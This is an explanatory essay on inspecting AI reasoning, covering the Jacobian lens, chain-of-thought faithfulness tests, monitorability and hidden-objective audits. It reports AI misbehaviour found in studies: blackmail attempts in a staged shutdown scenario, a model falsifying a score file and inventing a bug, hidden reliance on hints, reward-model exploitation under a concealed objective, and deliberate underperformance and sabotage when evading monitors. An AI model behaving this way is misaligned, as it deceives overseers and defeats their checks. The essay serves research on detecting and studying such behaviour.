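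The middle layers also seem to settle on one concept when the input is ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the name of a country with a numerical blend of two countries. In early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, they were usually close to those that one of the two countries would have produced. The two-fact matrix, by contrast, returned half France and half Italy for an input between Paris and Rome. A state that clearly represents one country is a better candidate for a step of reasoning than a mixture.

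### Changing a step the model never writes

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal first. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions without changing anything outside those directions, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. If a layer had only three activations, and the first two measured these concepts, the swap would turn (5, 1, 7) into (1, 5, 7). In the real model, both directions are spread over many activations.

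Swapping "spider" for "ant" worked about 17% earlier than swapping "8" for "6", which suggests that the model used the animal before it had the number. If the direction for "spider" also contained a little of "8", and the swap only exchanged one answer for another, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

The researchers repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The new answer became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

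They also tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activations. They averaged the activations over prompts that implied the same unspoken concept in different ways, then split the average into a J-space part, which accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Over 90 two-step prompts, swapping only the J-space part gave the new answer in 61% of trials, and swapping only the remainder did so in 28%. The latter figure fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space values at their original levels, so most of the remainder's effect had come from later layers writing the new concept back into the J-space. Holding these values fixed is the same precaution as holding the backup unit fixed in the network for Inspector Clouseau's beliefs.

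The clearest sequence of intermediate steps comes from an arithmetic problem. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49. The lens ranked 21 first around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only near the end. Changing each number inside the model affected the answer when the change was made at about the layer where the lens had shown that number.

When the researchers replaced 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5, the answer was 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, the answer was 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. These results fit a calculation in which the number replacing 21 still had to be doubled and the number replacing 42 did not. If the swap had merely pushed the model towards some number, both replacements should have had similar effects. The lens also showed "doubled", and changing it to "tripled" gave 70, or 21 × 3 + 7.

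However, swapping the 4 or the 17 in the J-space had almost no effect. The model added them outside the J-space, and only the total appeared in the lens. A reviewer can check that 21 is right but can't see how the model got it.

These results are less open to the objection Sutter and colleagues raised, that a flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm to any network. The J-lens is linear, and the researchers fitted it to ordinary text, without reference to spiders or sums, so they could not have tailored it to produce the steps they hoped to find.

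### One concept, many questions

A model can also use a single representation to answer several questions. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China", using the same edit in every prompt, changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, points out that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit could have changed at most one of the answers. This experiment is close to the test Budding proposed for tacit knowledge, which looks for a common cause behind several judgements.

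The swap worked much less often for other concepts. Across 16 kinds of question, it succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that the lens doesn't capture.

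According to the "global workspace" theory in neuroscience, people are conscious of information when many parts of the brain can use it at once. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to this workspace but take no position on whether the model has experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities between the two, but also discuss the limits of the comparison and propose further tests.

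The comparison bears on whether a model could report what it was reasoning about. When Sonnet 4.5 silently chose a sport and then named it, swapping "soccer" for "rugby" in its internal activity changed its report to "rugby". In a larger version of this experiment, swapping the J-space part of a concept brought the substitute into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the concept. Boghossian's account of reasoning also requires that the reasoner be able to become aware of why it draws a conclusion. A model can report "spider" without reporting that it said 8 because spiders have eight legs.

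### Skills that bypass the J-space

The J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the model's activations. To find out what the model does without it, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks involving passages in various languages. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
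| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

All five tasks require information about the language, but the model took that information from the J-space only for the first three. The results were similar across eight passages. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish between flexible and automatic processing to describe this difference. In flexible processing, the model has to report information or use it in a way the prompt specifies. Automatic processing is more like a practised skill, such as speaking grammatically without thinking about grammar.

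The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every kind of task, including those the swap didn't affect. So a reviewer who sees a concept there can't tell whether the answer depended on it.

In other cases, the lens does not show information that the model is using. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with fixed-width lines and break each line in about the right place, which requires some measure of how many characters it has written. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties in the J-space changed that answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

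In tests on 14 tasks, the researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token, over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The model classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. With the most extensive removal, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It also became worse than intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at completing analogies, summarising, translating and writing sonnets.

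A successful swap shows that the model can use a concept from the J-space, but an edit can sometimes control an answer that the model would normally have reached another way, as the experiments on editing facts in the weights showed. Accuracy near zero after the removal suggests that the model had no adequate alternative for the two-step questions. But Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict whether a new task will be a flexible one that needs the J-space or an automatic one that doesn't.

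### Looking for undisclosed reasons

The J-lens could be most useful to a reviewer when a model doesn't state what influenced it. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The lens showed "leverage" as the model read about the affair, but also "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the scenario as staged. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", it attempted blackmail in 13. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognising the test, although it still refused in most of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds.

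In one test, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures and "realistic" as it decided to make the edit. Gurnee and colleagues think "realistic" probably reflected an intention to make the figures plausible. That is a reasonable guess, but they tested the effect of removing concepts only in the blackmail scenario, so the readings here suggest causes but don't establish them.

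They also changed a model's behaviour by training what it would say if interrupted. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks and trained it to reflect on ethical principles when asked. They then tested it without interruptions, on progress reports from agents that had invented software bugs. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active in the J-space, and removing their directions raised the score to 0.22, so these readable concepts accounted for most of the change in behaviour.

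An active concept doesn't always determine what the model writes. When the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it normally rejected, "BUT" became prominent in the lens. The model still argued for the option in 88% of these cases.

### Words without sentences

The word "fake" has appeared in the lens's output as a sign that a model has recognised a staged scenario. In another audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one, and the lens showed "fake" just as the model was about to add the invented bug. The word seems to reflect a judgement about the world in the first case and a plan in the second, so a reviewer can't tell from the word alone which it reflects.

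Unlike Chalmers's proposed thought log, the J-lens lists only separate concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how they fit together. An active concept also doesn't always correspond to something the model has concluded or even read. For example, after the model read a single word of a list, "shark", the readout included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean".

This mattered when the researchers gave readouts to an automated auditor. The auditor examined a conversation in which a model had been shown a program that rewarded even numbers. When a user asked for an odd number, the model answered 42. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the auditor considered too weak to establish that the model suspected a test. The auditor reached the expected conclusion when it used a different method, which describes activations in sentences. However, the researchers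 had taken their expected answers from that method, so the comparison favoured it.

The basic lens is also limited to concepts that are a single token. It showed blackmail as "black", so the researchers had to guess the rest. They also built a version with directions for about 12,700 common words, including some longer than one token. By using it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, they changed the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But this version sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

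Some readouts make no sense, and about three in ten of the two-step swaps failed even on the larger models. A reviewer can't take a failed swap as proof that the step played no part, because the model may have reached the answer another way, the lens may have had the wrong direction for the concept, or the change may have been too weak.

### An improved lens and checks by other people

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) reported an improved version called the J++ lens. The original averages over all token positions equally, although some add mostly noise. The new version sorts each layer's activations into groups, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the J++ lens showed intermediate steps more reliably, but they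 describe their results as preliminary. It is still a linear map that produces a list of words, so it doesn't show a reviewer how the words are related.

Others have tried the original lens on open models, with mixed success. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the lens initially did worse than the comparison method in all 11 layers tested. Keeping only the largest 1% of the numbers in the Jacobian appeared to help, since the lens then did better in seven layers, but its top suggestions were only filler such as commas and spaces, which score well because they are common in any text. A different change to the fitting improved early-layer results by up to 20 times.

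The failure shows that a readout with no useful content can still score well. It doesn't refute the findings of Gurnee and colleagues, because GPT-2 is much smaller than the models they studied, and it leaves open how large a model must be for the lens to work. *JLence* is an independent attempt to rebuild the method and repeat its experiments on four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* lets visitors try the method on open models, including a Qwen model that answers the spider question without writing any reasoning first.

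### The four tests, by kind of task

The evidence is strongest for short problems with a known intermediate result, such as the spider question and the calculation that gives 49. When a swap succeeds on one of these, the model has a separate step that affects the answer and that a person can read. The step can also be right or wrong, even if it is a single word, because the question supplies the rest of the claim. As an answer to "which animal spins webs?", "spider" means that spiders spin webs, which a reviewer could check without knowing anything else about the model.

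For a loan decision, it is much harder to work out a concept's meaning from the surrounding question. "Debt" in the readout could mean that the applicant has too much of it, has just paid it off or works for a debt charity. Even if an experiment shows that the concept influenced the refusal, nobody can judge it right or wrong until they know what the model represented about the debt. The lens can help a reviewer decide what to investigate, but it can't provide the whole argument.

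A reviewer can learn even less from the J-lens about how a model performs practised skills, such as continuing a Spanish passage or breaking lines. The model may perform them in separate steps, which circuit tracing or a study of the weights might reveal, but the J-lens doesn't show those steps in a form that explains the result.

On longer problems, a model can write down its intermediate results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing the J-space hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance much more when it had to answer immediately than when it could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues think the model used its written working to hold results that it would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space.

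## Tests of whether written reasoning reports the computation

A model's written reasoning is much more like the clerk's note than a list of active concepts is. It is in sentences, so its steps are separate and readable, and a reviewer can judge many of them right or wrong. But the steps may not have caused the answer, as when the clerk did the sum after deciding.

A model's written steps can be a record of what it did inside its forward passes, or working memory that later passes use. For example, a model computing (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 might work out 49 before writing "4 + 17 = 21, and twice 21 is 42". The text is then at best a record, and possibly an inaccurate record of how it got 49. If the model instead writes 21, reads it back in the next pass and doubles it, it is using the text as memory.

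Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which such text can mislead and name a test for each:

| How the text misleads | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes a justification | Plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it |
| The model needs to write to get the answer, but the words don't describe its computation | Cut or alter the text and see how the answer changes |
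| The wording carries a hidden code | Reword the text without changing its meaning and see whether accuracy drops |

### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known version of the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they showed models a few solved multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 chose the suggested option more often, and accuracy on a set of 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

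In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained a model in settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

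These percentages depend on which cases researchers count. The version used in *CRoS* (2026) starts with questions the model answers correctly on its own, then adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. Suppose the model gets 1,000 questions right, switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them, and mentions the hint's influence in 50 of those. It scores 50 out of 200, or 25%, and the other 800 questions don't count. The questions are open-ended because, if there were four options to choose from, a model that switched answers at random would sometimes pick the hinted one.

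A low score means that the text often leaves out something that changed the answer. That is a serious problem for a reviewer of loan decisions, because an applicant's district could influence a decision as a hint does. But the rest of the text may still have affected the answer, and the score doesn't measure how often models omit influences that nobody planted. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's audits in 2026 still found unfaithful thinking, though less of it in its more powerful models.

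### Cutting and altering the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning off partway, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it, or replaced it with a row of dots. Removing the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on some sets of science questions. Most of the reasoning written for those science questions therefore made no difference to the answer.

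An unchanged answer doesn't rule out that the model used the number it originally wrote. If a researcher changes a written 21 to 22, the model may correct the error, redo the sum and still answer 49, even if it used the 21 the first time. The experiment on Inspector Clouseau's beliefs can mislead in the same way.

A changed answer is also ambiguous, because each additional token gives a transformer another position at which to compute, whatever the token is. Lanham and colleagues used the dots to check for this and found that they didn't help. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a different result for GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that OpenAI released in September 2026. The model could not write any reasoning, but each question ended with a count, "1, 2, 3" and so on. With 500 numbers, accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points from 77%, although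 the numbers contained no information about the problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by about 4 points.

When removing a chain of thought hurts performance, the model may have lost the computation that the extra tokens allowed, as well as the information in the words. Comparing the model's performance with the original text and with filler of the same length separates the two effects.

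### Changing what the text says mattered

Researchers can also test a model's stated reasons by changing the facts they cite. Suppose a model refuses a loan and writes that monthly debts of £1,200 exceed half of a £2,000 income. A researcher lowers the debts to £800 and changes nothing else. If the stated reason was decisive, the model should now approve the loan. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose scoring such a pair of cases 0 if the text explains the difference in the model's behaviour and −1 if it doesn't. They also suggest training models to raise this score, so that the models' explanations match their behaviour.

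Harry Mayne and colleagues tested 18 leading models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) and found that the models' explanations helped predict their behaviour. This is weaker evidence that the explanations describe how the models reach their answers, because an explanation can predict every answer and still describe the wrong method. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the 1. That method correctly predicts the total of any two numbers, but the model had used a different one.

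This test can also miss a second reason for a refusal. If the model would refuse anyone with high debts and also anyone from a certain district, lowering the debts of an applicant from another district reverses the refusal, and an explanation that cites only debts passes. The researcher also has to vary facts that the explanation doesn't mention, which again requires knowing what to look for.

### Text as the model's working state

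Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that people who ask whether the text is a good explanation misunderstand what it is for. They compare the model to someone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. Between wipes, the person can read the board and add one word. This person would write whatever helped them continue, perhaps in abbreviations nobody else understood, and would leave out most of the thinking behind each word. A language model is in a similar position because the text is all that needs to carry over from one forward pass to the next. The model also keeps some earlier activations to save time, but it could recompute all of them from the text.

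Their main example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, each from the ones before it. The program needs 14 to get 42, but the list doesn't explain how it calculated 42. A program could also write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, subtracting 10 whenever it reads a number and adding 10 whenever it writes one. It would work just as well, but anyone who took the written numbers literally would misunderstand them.

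The distinction is useful, but it is a weaker objection to inspection than Levy and colleagues suggest. A reviewer who knows the rule can check 42 by calculating 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 from the earlier numbers. The list is separate, causally effective, readable and open to correction, even though it doesn't explain how the program multiplies. The clerk's note doesn't explain how the clerk's brain multiplied 12 by 40 either. A reviewer needs the intermediate results and the reasons for each step between them, but usually doesn't need to know how each result was produced.

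The example with 10 added is more threatening because it appears to pass the readability test but fails it. Levy and colleagues show that such a code is possible, but not that models use one. They suggest that models might not, because training on ordinary language may push them to use words with their ordinary meanings. Rewording the text did little harm in Lanham and colleagues' experiments, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that GPT-6 Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text.

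Levy and colleagues also treat it as established that written reasoning is not a faithful explanation. The experiments they cite support the narrower claim that it often leaves out causes of the model's answer and that parts of it sometimes don't affect that answer.

### Writing on after settling the answer

In the hint tests, researchers know what the text left out because they planted it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for something that can happen on any question, when a model has effectively chosen its answer but keeps writing as if it hadn't. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions and estimated the final answer at many points in each text, by three methods:

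- A probe, which is a small classifier trained for this purpose, predicted the answer from the model's activations.
- The researchers interrupted the model and made it answer at once.
- Another language model read the text so far and named the answer it had reached, or replied that it couldn't tell.

If the first two methods succeed long before the third, the model is ready to give an answer that its text doesn't yet reveal. This was common on MMLU, a broad set of mostly factual questions. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had assigned more than 90% probability to the final answer before R1 wrote its first word.

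On GPQA Diamond, where the questions usually take several steps, the probe's accuracy on R1's activations rose at almost the same rate as the reader's accuracy on R1's text. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the two rates. For R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the difference was smaller on the harder questions but still present.

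Text that a model writes after settling on an answer isn't necessarily dishonest. It may serve as a check, which matters if it could change the answer. In one Python question, R1 first favoured an answer based on Python 2, then corrected itself because the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed along with the text. Reconsiderations and sudden realisations were also about half as frequent in the 215 of 522 MMLU responses where the probe was confident throughout, which suggests that they usually reflect real uncertainty. However, the researchers found no consistent order between these moments and shifts in the probe, so they couldn't establish whether writing "wait" changes the answer the model favours or follows that change.

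For the easier questions, most of the checking seems to have made little difference. Stopping R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. A reviewer might carefully assess the written reasons for rejecting option C even though the model had never been likely to choose it.

### Detecting unfaithful text from activations

If activations reveal when a model has settled on an answer, they might also reveal when its text is unfaithful. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Jacobian lens in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They fed each question and its reasoning into a small open model and used the lens to track which concepts were active in each layer at five stages of the text. A simple classifier then learned to separate faithful texts from unfaithful ones. Words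 such as "text", "provided" and "assess" tended to be more active for the faithful texts.

The scores here are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts. Guessing scores 0.5. Across five sets of labelled texts, the classifier averaged about 0.74, while small language models that judged the written text averaged between 0.50 and 0.58. With 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful texts, a detector scoring 0.74 would mislabel about 52. The classifier did best on 1,016 texts that had followed a planted hint (0.85 or 0.88, depending on the open model) and worst on biomedical questions (0.64 or 0.62).

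The activations mostly came from a different model than the one that wrote the text, so they can show how a small model responds to the text but not what the writing model computed and left out. The hint results also provide little evidence about hidden processes, because the labels depended mainly on whether the text mentioned relying on the hint. A careful reader who could see the hint should be able to determine that from the text, so the judges probably scored poorly because they were small. The method may still help reviewers choose which texts to examine first.

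### When a model can't answer without writing

Defenders of written reasoning accept that models can rationalise easy answers, but they argue that the text is more trustworthy when the task is too hard to do without it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a standard transformer has to use the text as working memory when a calculation is too long for one forward pass.

A model can leave a motive out of a rationalisation and still succeed at its task, but if it needs the text to work out a plan, it fails when it leaves the plan out. Scott Emmons and colleagues tested this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) by giving models harmful tasks hard enough to require written reasoning. The models could hide this reasoning from a monitor only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people. OpenAI's 2026 tests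 of GPT-6 Astra fit this pattern less well. When told to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage, but OpenAI thinks this may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

R1's results on GPQA Diamond also support the reply, as does *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). In that study, answers depended more on the written steps when problems required more computation and when developers had trained the model to reason. Larger models without that training often gave answers that did not depend on their written steps.

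The models Chen and colleagues tested mentioned hints less often on GPQA than on the easier MMLU. The rate was 44% lower for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 32% lower for R1. This result is compatible with the reply, though it seems to conflict with it. A hint makes a hard question easy because the model can copy the answer instead of working it out, so the text is no longer necessary. A reviewer therefore can't infer from a question's difficulty that the model worked out the answer.

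Which problems are too hard to solve without written reasoning also depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra answered 89% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly without writing any reasoning, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5. R1 seemed to need its written reasoning for many of these questions, but that is weak evidence about whether Astra does. Astra scored only 31% on sudoku and 15% on KenKen, another number puzzle, so written reasoning could help it on some problems. A reviewer with access to the model can check this by running the same kind of case with written reasoning switched off. If the model does just as well, the text may not contribute to its answers.

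Written reasoning can be incomplete even when the model can't reach its decision without it. A model that must write "the applicant's debts are too high" before deciding may have applied a stricter debt limit for some districts, and that step could happen within a single forward pass without being written down.

### How well people report their own reasons

People misreport their reasons too. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. Although the pairs were identical, 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% chose the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. The shoppers were no better at reporting the influence of position than the models were at reporting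 the influence of planted hints.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then used a conjuring trick to hand over the face the person had rejected. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. In many of the other cases, they explained their choice by citing features of the face they had been handed, which could not have been their reason for choosing the other one. The researchers called this choice blindness.

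These results make it hard to argue that a model isn't reasoning because it misreports its reasons, since the same argument would apply to people. But they don't make the model's reports more reliable. When a decision matters, reviewers check a person's account against other evidence by counting the chairs, reading the contract or comparing how the same official treated similar applicants. The human evidence supports treating a model's account with the same suspicion.

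The comparison is also inexact because the shoppers explained themselves afterwards, while a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it. A person who talks or makes notes while solving a problem is a better match. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people's reports can be accurate when they say aloud what they are already attending to, but are less reliable when they explain why they did something. This resembles the difference in a chain of thought between text that holds an intermediate result and text that justifies a choice.

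Reviewers can also reasonably expect stronger evidence about a model's reasons than people can give about their own, because anyone with access to the model can rerun it on the same question with one fact changed. Repeating a choice of stockings this way, with only their order changed, would require wiping the shopper's memory, which nobody can do.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Turning activations into a token discards most of their information. A choice among 50,000 tokens carries at most about 16 bits, whereas the activations behind it contain thousands of numbers. Shibo Hao and colleagues therefore introduced Coconut in 2024, a method that feeds the last layer's activations directly back into the model as its next input. The model repeats this step several times before writing its answer.

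On a logic test that rewards exploring several paths, a small GPT-2 model scored 97.0% with Coconut and 77.5% with written reasoning. On school mathematics, it scored lower with Coconut (34.1%) than with written reasoning (42.9%).

Training is one obstacle to reasoning in vectors instead of text. A model learning to write receives the correct text up to each point, so an early mistake doesn't affect later positions. Nobody has correct vectors to supply in the same way. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) explains that each vector therefore depends on the model's own earlier ones, and that training corrects only the response that follows. The departure from ordinary training grows with every step, which favours short chains of vectors.

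Other designs keep the written reasoning and add a second channel. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes models that feed the top layer's activations back in along with each written token. The billion-parameter models matched or came close to standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and they could also produce shorter written reasoning. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before each token, which lengthens the unwritten computation without adding parameters.

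Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that this, if true, could be the worst development for AI safety so far. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computation in its most advanced models was at most about twice as deep as in GPT-4. Doubling the depth of the 80-layer transformer described earlier would give it 320 stages in each pass. That is far fewer than the 160,000 stages the original transformer has over a thousand written tokens, so a long calculation would still need text.

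Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. They write that by late 2026 nobody had confirmed that any leading model reasons in continuous vectors instead of words.

If a model reasoned in a series of vectors instead of words, each vector would be a separate stage, and researchers could change it to see what depended on it. But nobody could read it without a tool such as the J-lens. Written reasoning can have the opposite problem, because people can read steps that had no effect on the answer.

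## How people and institutions have reviewed AI reasoning in practice

A reviewer who has only a model's written reasoning must read it and judge which steps affected the answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people can do this. They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, write out their reasoning on 15 school mathematics problems. They then deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the meaning changed, they concluded that the later sentence depended on the deleted one.

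Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 questions about these texts. For each question, they chose which of four marked sentences would change a later target sentence if deleted. Only one choice was correct, so guessing would score 25%. Although participants also saw how the changed sentence would begin, they averaged 29%, and the best scored 48%. People with a scientific background or experience with this kind of text did no better.

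Agreement between participants didn't reliably indicate the correct sentence either. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only about 40% of the time. Average accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. A score below chance suggests participants weren't just guessing, and may have been following a sensible rule that often led to the wrong sentence.

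In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model began to discuss what to find first. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance.

This example also shows a weakness of the test. Deleting the sentence with the distance changed nothing, perhaps because the model could still read the distance in the problem. Deleting the filler changed what the model wrote next, but may not have changed its answer. A reader who chose the sentence with the distance identified the fact that supports the target sentence, which is often what a reviewer needs. The low scores show that people can't predict how one sentence leads to the next, but they don't show that people misunderstand the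 argument.

### Finding the steps that changed the outcome

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each reasoning step affected a model's final answer. They had the model continue 50 times from each point in its reasoning and recorded what share of the continuations reached its original answer. They defined a step's importance as the change in that share from just before the step to just after it.

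In a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made a setup error and should check again. This did not change the probability of reaching its original answer. Later it wrote, in similar words, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were confident that it changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of steps qualified in the main test, which used a small Qwen3 model. They then used other language models, not people, to pick out these steps from the text. The best of these models scored between a ninth and a sixth of what was achievable given the random variation between runs.

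Training a model for this task helped, but mostly when the original answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps the trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in responses with wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in responses with right ones. Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than the insights behind a correct answer. Also, the decisive step in a wrong response is often easy to find because it states the answer.

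A step can also be necessary without being consequential in this sense. If a model always correctly calculates that 4 + 17 is 21, writing it down doesn't change the probability of a correct final answer, even if the model uses the 21 afterwards. The measure therefore identifies the points where the outcome was still open. Those are good places to start reviewing a disputed case, but finding them requires rerunning the model many times, which a reviewer with only the text can't do.

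### A blind audit of a model with a hidden objective

Reviewers with access to the model and its training data can do much better. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective that it wouldn't reveal. They then gave four teams three days to find the objective.

The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues wrote documents describing supposed flaws in these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on the documents. They also trained it to exploit some of the flaws. The model then exploited others that were described only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits.

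The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it. The successful teams looked for revealing features in the activations, tried to provoke strange behaviour in conversation, and searched the training data, which was particularly useful because it included the documents about reward models.

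Marks and colleagues later tried other methods without the blind set-up. In one, they had the model write the user's side of a conversation. It then revealed some of the flaws it had learned to exploit, because it had been trained to hide them only in the assistant's replies.

The audit is good evidence that people can discover what a model is disposed to do, but weaker evidence that they can inspect its reasoning, because much of what the teams found was in the training data. Four teams are also too few to establish how much the weights would have helped without the data. An outside auditor may not have access to either the weights or the data, and wouldn't know in advance that there was something to find.

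In 2026, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent audited the models and did best with tools that used another model to generate many different prompts, although methods for examining the models' internals also helped in some cases. Some tools produced good evidence on their own but didn't improve the agent's results, so part of the difficulty was knowing what to conclude from the evidence.

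### How well a monitor can follow GPT-6 Astra

AI developers also test their models before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor reading it is less able to work out what the model did.

In these tests, Astra performs a task and GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor, answers a question about it. The question might be whether a planted hint changed Astra's answer, which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score combines the proportion of real cases the monitor catches with the proportion of other cases it clears. If we multiply the two, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

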